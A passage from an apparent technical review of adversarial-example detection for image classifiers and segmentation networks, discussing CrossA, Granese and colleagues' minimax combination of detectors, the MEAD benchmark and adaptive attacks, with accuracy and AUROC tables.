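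They then tested the classifiers on attacks with budgets of 4, 8 and 16, and on different types of attack. One type made the network output the segmentation of an unrelated image, another removed every pedestrian from the output, and a third altered only a small patch of the image. For the patch attack, they tuned CrossA on one network and tested it on another of similar accuracy, so both the attack and the network were new.

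The main measure was the share of images that a classifier correctly labelled as clean or attacked. On Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes, CrossA reached 96.89% against the attack that removes pedestrians from the output of DeepLabv3+, a convolutional network. This attack changes few pixels, so it should barely affect average entropy. But it should lower the average probability of the pedestrian class, which may be how CrossA detected it.

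Detection was worse against untargeted iterative FGSM, which pushes pixels towards any wrong class, even though this attack did a lot of damage. Maag and Fischer found that the network then predicted only a few classes, often with low uncertainty over large areas, and that average uncertainty fell below its level on clean images. The targeted version, on which CrossA was tuned, raised uncertainty more than any other attack. The same reversal affected Feinman and colleagues' detector when its weights came from FGSM, but the results for CrossA were less drastic.

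Maag and colleagues extended the tests to five networks and added PGD and two attacks designed for segmentation. They tuned CrossA on single-step targeted FGSM, again with a budget of 2, and added a small neural network that used the whole map of pixel entropies instead of averages. They report an average accuracy of 89.36% across attacks and networks.

Tuning on an attack did not always help. On DDRNet, another convolutional network, the classifiers tuned only on clean images outperformed the supervised ones. Maag and colleagues concluded that the weak FGSM attack carried little information about the other attacks on this network. On two transformers, SETR and SegFormer, CrossA clearly outperformed the others. Examples of attacked images may have been more useful there because the transformers were often harder to attack, which left smaller changes to detect.

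The 89.36% accuracy is also optimistic, because the researchers tried 40 thresholds for each test and reported the accuracy at the best one. A defender facing a new attack would not have the labelled examples of it needed to choose that threshold. If half the images are clean, this accuracy means that the false alarm rate and the share of missed attacks add up to about 21%. Both studies also assume that the attacker has no access to the detector, so neither includes an adaptive attack.

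### Preparing for the worst case

A defender who does not know which attack to expect could choose the detector with the best average performance or the one with the best worst-case performance. Suppose detector A catches 95% of one attack and 50% of another, while detector B catches 50% of the first and 85% of the second.

| Strategy | First attack | Second attack | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
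| Always A | 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 50% |
| Always B | 50% | 85% | 67.5% | 50% |
| A with probability 0.4375, otherwise B | 69.7% | 69.7% | 69.7% | 69.7% |

If the two attacks are equally common, always using A gives the best average detection rate. But an attacker who learns that the defender always uses A will use the second attack and succeed half the time. A defender who instead chooses A at random with probability p catches 0.5 + 0.45p of the first attack and 0.85 − 0.35p of the second. The two rates are equal at p = 0.4375. Compared with always using A, this lowers the average detection rate by about 3 percentage points but raises the worst-case rate by nearly 20.

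Flagging an input when either detector flags it would catch at least 95% and 85% of the attacks, but would add false alarms. Choosing at random between two detectors that each have a 5% false alarm rate keeps the rate at 5%.

The minimax method of Granese and colleagues applies the worst-case idea to the detectors' outputs for a single input rather than to their detection rates. Detector k gives a probability qₖ that the input is an attack, and the method looks for one probability q to replace them all. The original objective is

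minimize over q the largest value of −qₖ log q − (1 − qₖ) log(1 − q) over all k

This is the expected logarithmic loss from reporting q if detector k's probability is correct. Granese and colleagues minimize an upper bound on it instead, which amounts to choosing the q whose largest KL divergence from any detector's output is as small as possible. They prove that the solution is a weighted average of the outputs, with the weights that maximize

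H(Σ wₖqₖ) − Σ wₖH(qₖ)

H(q) is the entropy of the two probabilities q and 1 − q. This expression is again mutual information, with detectors in place of plausible models and weights that can be unequal. So the method finds the weights that maximize the detectors' disagreement.

The weights differ for every input, and computing them requires no training data. The 2023 version uses a general-purpose optimizer. In the 2024 version, Granese and colleagues use the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which starts from equal weights and repeatedly increases the weight of the detectors whose outputs differ most from the current average.

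With two possible outcomes, the exact solution depends only on the detectors' highest and lowest probabilities. The divergence from q grows as a detector's output moves away from q, so the largest divergence always comes from one of those two probabilities. The table compares the method with a simple average for four detectors.

| Detector outputs | Simple average | Minimax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
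| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 0.99, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.79 |

In the first row, one detector raises an alarm and overrides three that are confident the input is clean. This is useful if only that detector was trained on the attack, but one detector's false alarm also overrides the others on a clean input. The second row has the same minimax score as the first, even though three detectors raise an alarm instead of one. The method is optimal for the worst case among the detectors' outputs, but this does not guarantee the best detection rate.

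### Several attacks on the same image

Granese and colleagues evaluated the method with MEAD, a test that some of them had introduced in 2022. MEAD attacks each image in several ways and discards the versions that fail to fool the classifier. The detector succeeds on an image only if it flags every remaining version.

Requiring a detector to catch every attacked version of an image is much stricter than averaging over attacks. If a detector catches each of 13 versions with probability 0.95, and its errors are independent, it catches all 13 only 51% of the time. The chance-level AUROC also drops from 0.5 to 1/13, or about 0.08, if the scores of 12 attacked versions and the clean images are independent and follow the same distribution.

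The four combined detectors were small networks that used only the classifier's logits. Each was trained to recognize PGD attacks that used a different loss function, all under the max norm with ε = 0.125 on CIFAR-10. The tests changed the budget, the norm and the algorithm. The table compares the combination's AUROC with that of NSS, a single detector that looks for changes in the statistical regularities of natural photographs. NSS was also trained on PGD, but with ε = 0.03125. The figures are from the 2024 version.

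| Attacks on each CIFAR-10 image | Versions | Minimax combination | NSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, FGSM and BIM, ε = 0.03125 | Up to 12 | 0.823 | 0.830 |
| PGD, FGSM and BIM, ε = 0.25 | Up to 12 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| PGD, FGSM and BIM, ε = 0.5 | Up to 12 | 0.946 | 0.825 |
| PGD, FGSM, BIM and Square Attack, ε = 0.125 | Up to 13 | 0.889 | 0.094 |
| PGD, L2 budget of 0.25 | Up to 4 | 0.572 | 0.532 |
| PGD, L2 budget of 1 | Up to 4 | 0.914 | 0.764 |
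| DeepFool | 1 | 0.823 | 0.570 |
| CW, L2 version | 1 | 0.534 | 0.564 |
| Small rotations and shifts | 1 | 0.827 | 0.885 |

The combination transfers well to most larger budgets and reasonably well to DeepFool, but it is barely better than chance against the L2 version of CW. To catch 95% of the attacks, it would have to reject 8.8% of clean images for the ε = 0.25 group, 53.7% for DeepFool and 92.3% for CW.

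A single attack, Square Attack, explains the gain of 79.5 percentage points over NSS that Granese and colleagues highlight in the group with 13 versions. Square Attack changes square regions at random and uses no gradients. Against it alone, NSS had an AUROC of 0.094, so it evidently rated most of the attacked images as more natural than clean ones. The comparison shows how badly one new attack can defeat a detector, rather than the general effect of facing 13 attacks at once.

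The combination also did worse against a version of AutoAttack that Granese and colleagues adapted to this test. Under the max norm, the combination's AUROC was between 0.757 and 0.786 at every budget, and catching 95% of attacks would have required rejecting about 60% of clean images.

The budget of the PGD images used to train the four detectors made a large difference. The next table gives the combination's AUROC on CIFAR-10 for each training budget.

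| Training budget | DeepFool | PGD, FGSM and BIM, ε = 0.0625 | The same, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03125 | 0.910 | 0.690 | 0.720 |
| 0.0625 | 0.872 | 0.853 | 0.918 |
| 0.125 | 0.816 | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| 0.25 | 0.697 | 0.907 | 0.941 |
| 0.5 | 0.562 | 0.813 | 0.916 |

Training on weak attacks is best for DeepFool, which makes minimal changes, but worst for large budgets. Maag and Fischer's reason for tuning on a weak attack is therefore only half right: it can help with subtle attacks at the cost of missing obvious ones. The main results use a training budget of 0.125, which is the best of the five in both groups of larger attacks. If the researchers chose it because of these results, the test attacks were not entirely unseen. (They compared the same budgets for NSS, so it may have had a similar advantage.)

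### When another detector helps

Granese and colleagues also added NSS as a fifth detector for the CIFAR-10 attacks where NSS or another established detector had beaten the combination of four. This always improved the combination, which then usually beat the established detector too. NSS uses pixel statistics rather than logits, so it could contribute information that the other four lacked.

Results on SVHN, the house-number photographs, were less favourable. In one experiment, Granese and colleagues used PGD with the same four loss functions as in training and a budget of 0.0625. The four detectors together had an AUROC of 0.946 and NSS alone had 0.912, but all five together had only 0.874. This may be because the minimax score depends on the two extreme outputs, so one mistaken detector can change it greatly even when the others are right.

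Conditions are most favorable to the theory when the combination includes a specialized detector for every attack the attacker uses. Even then, a single good detector can do better. Against PGD with all four losses on CIFAR-10, the combination scored 0.956 and NSS 0.873 at ε = 0.03125, but at ε = 0.25 the combination scored 0.965 and NSS 0.996.

For an attack that none of the detectors was trained on, Granese and colleagues give an upper bound on the error rate. If it is clear which inputs count as attacks, the bound is

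error on the new attack ≤ error on known attacks + d

where d is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the known and new attacks give to any set of images. If the error on known attacks is 5%, d must be at most 0.1 to guarantee an error of no more than 15% on the new one. This means that no set of images can be more than 5 percentage points likelier under one attack than under the other. PGD and DeepFool rarely produce the same image, so d is probably close to its maximum of 2. The bound then permits an error rate above 100%, which guarantees nothing.

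### Are several detectors harder to evade than one?

Granese and colleagues argue that evading several detectors at once should be difficult, perhaps prohibitively so, because an attacker would need access to every detector and the defender could keep adding new ones. They leave testing this claim to future work, but they test informed attackers in an appendix to the same paper, and their results provide some evidence against it.

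Each attack in the appendix is designed to simultaneously fool the classifier and either one detector or all four. The table gives the combined detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 when the attack places the weight on evading detection that was usually the most effective of those tested.

| Attacks | Detectors ignored | One targeted at a time | All four targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, FGSM and BIM, ε = 0.0625 | 0.920 | 0.443 | 0.379 |
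| PGD, FGSM and BIM, ε = 0.5 | 0.946 | 0.621 | 0.367 |
| The same with Square Attack, ε = 0.125 | 0.889 | 0.486 | 0.385 |
| PGD, L2 budget of 1 | 0.914 | 0.527 | 0.472 |

Targeting all four detectors worked better than targeting one, so the others offer some protection, but not much. At ε = 0.0625, targeting one lowers the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.443, and targeting all four lowers it only a little further. The detectors have the same design and use the same logits, so an input change that evades one probably often evades the others. Adding more such detectors would make attacks only slightly harder.

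These AUROCs come from the strict test, in which the detector must flag every version of an image. A value of 0.379 therefore means only that at least one version of an attacked image often looks safer than a clean image. The typical attacked image may not. The test is realistic in this respect, because an attacker who can try several versions needs only one to succeed.

Oddly, putting more weight on evasion usually made the attacks easier to detect. At ε = 0.0625, when the attack targeted all four detectors, the AUROC was 0.379 at a weight of 0.1 and 0.658 at a weight of 10. A real attacker would use the setting that worked best, and might find a better one than the four settings Granese and colleagues tried.

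In a further test at ε = 0.25, each detector was retrained on adaptive attacks designed against it. The four retrained detectors had AUROCs of 0.263 to 0.362 individually and 0.546 combined. Combining them helped, but a defender using the combination would still have to reject 73% of clean images to catch 95% of the attacks.

Signals that differ more may be harder to evade together, as USAD's two statistics were under a five-step adaptive attack. But neither Zhou and colleagues nor Granese and colleagues measured how much more effort, such as a larger change or more steps, an attacker needed to evade the combination than to evade one detector.
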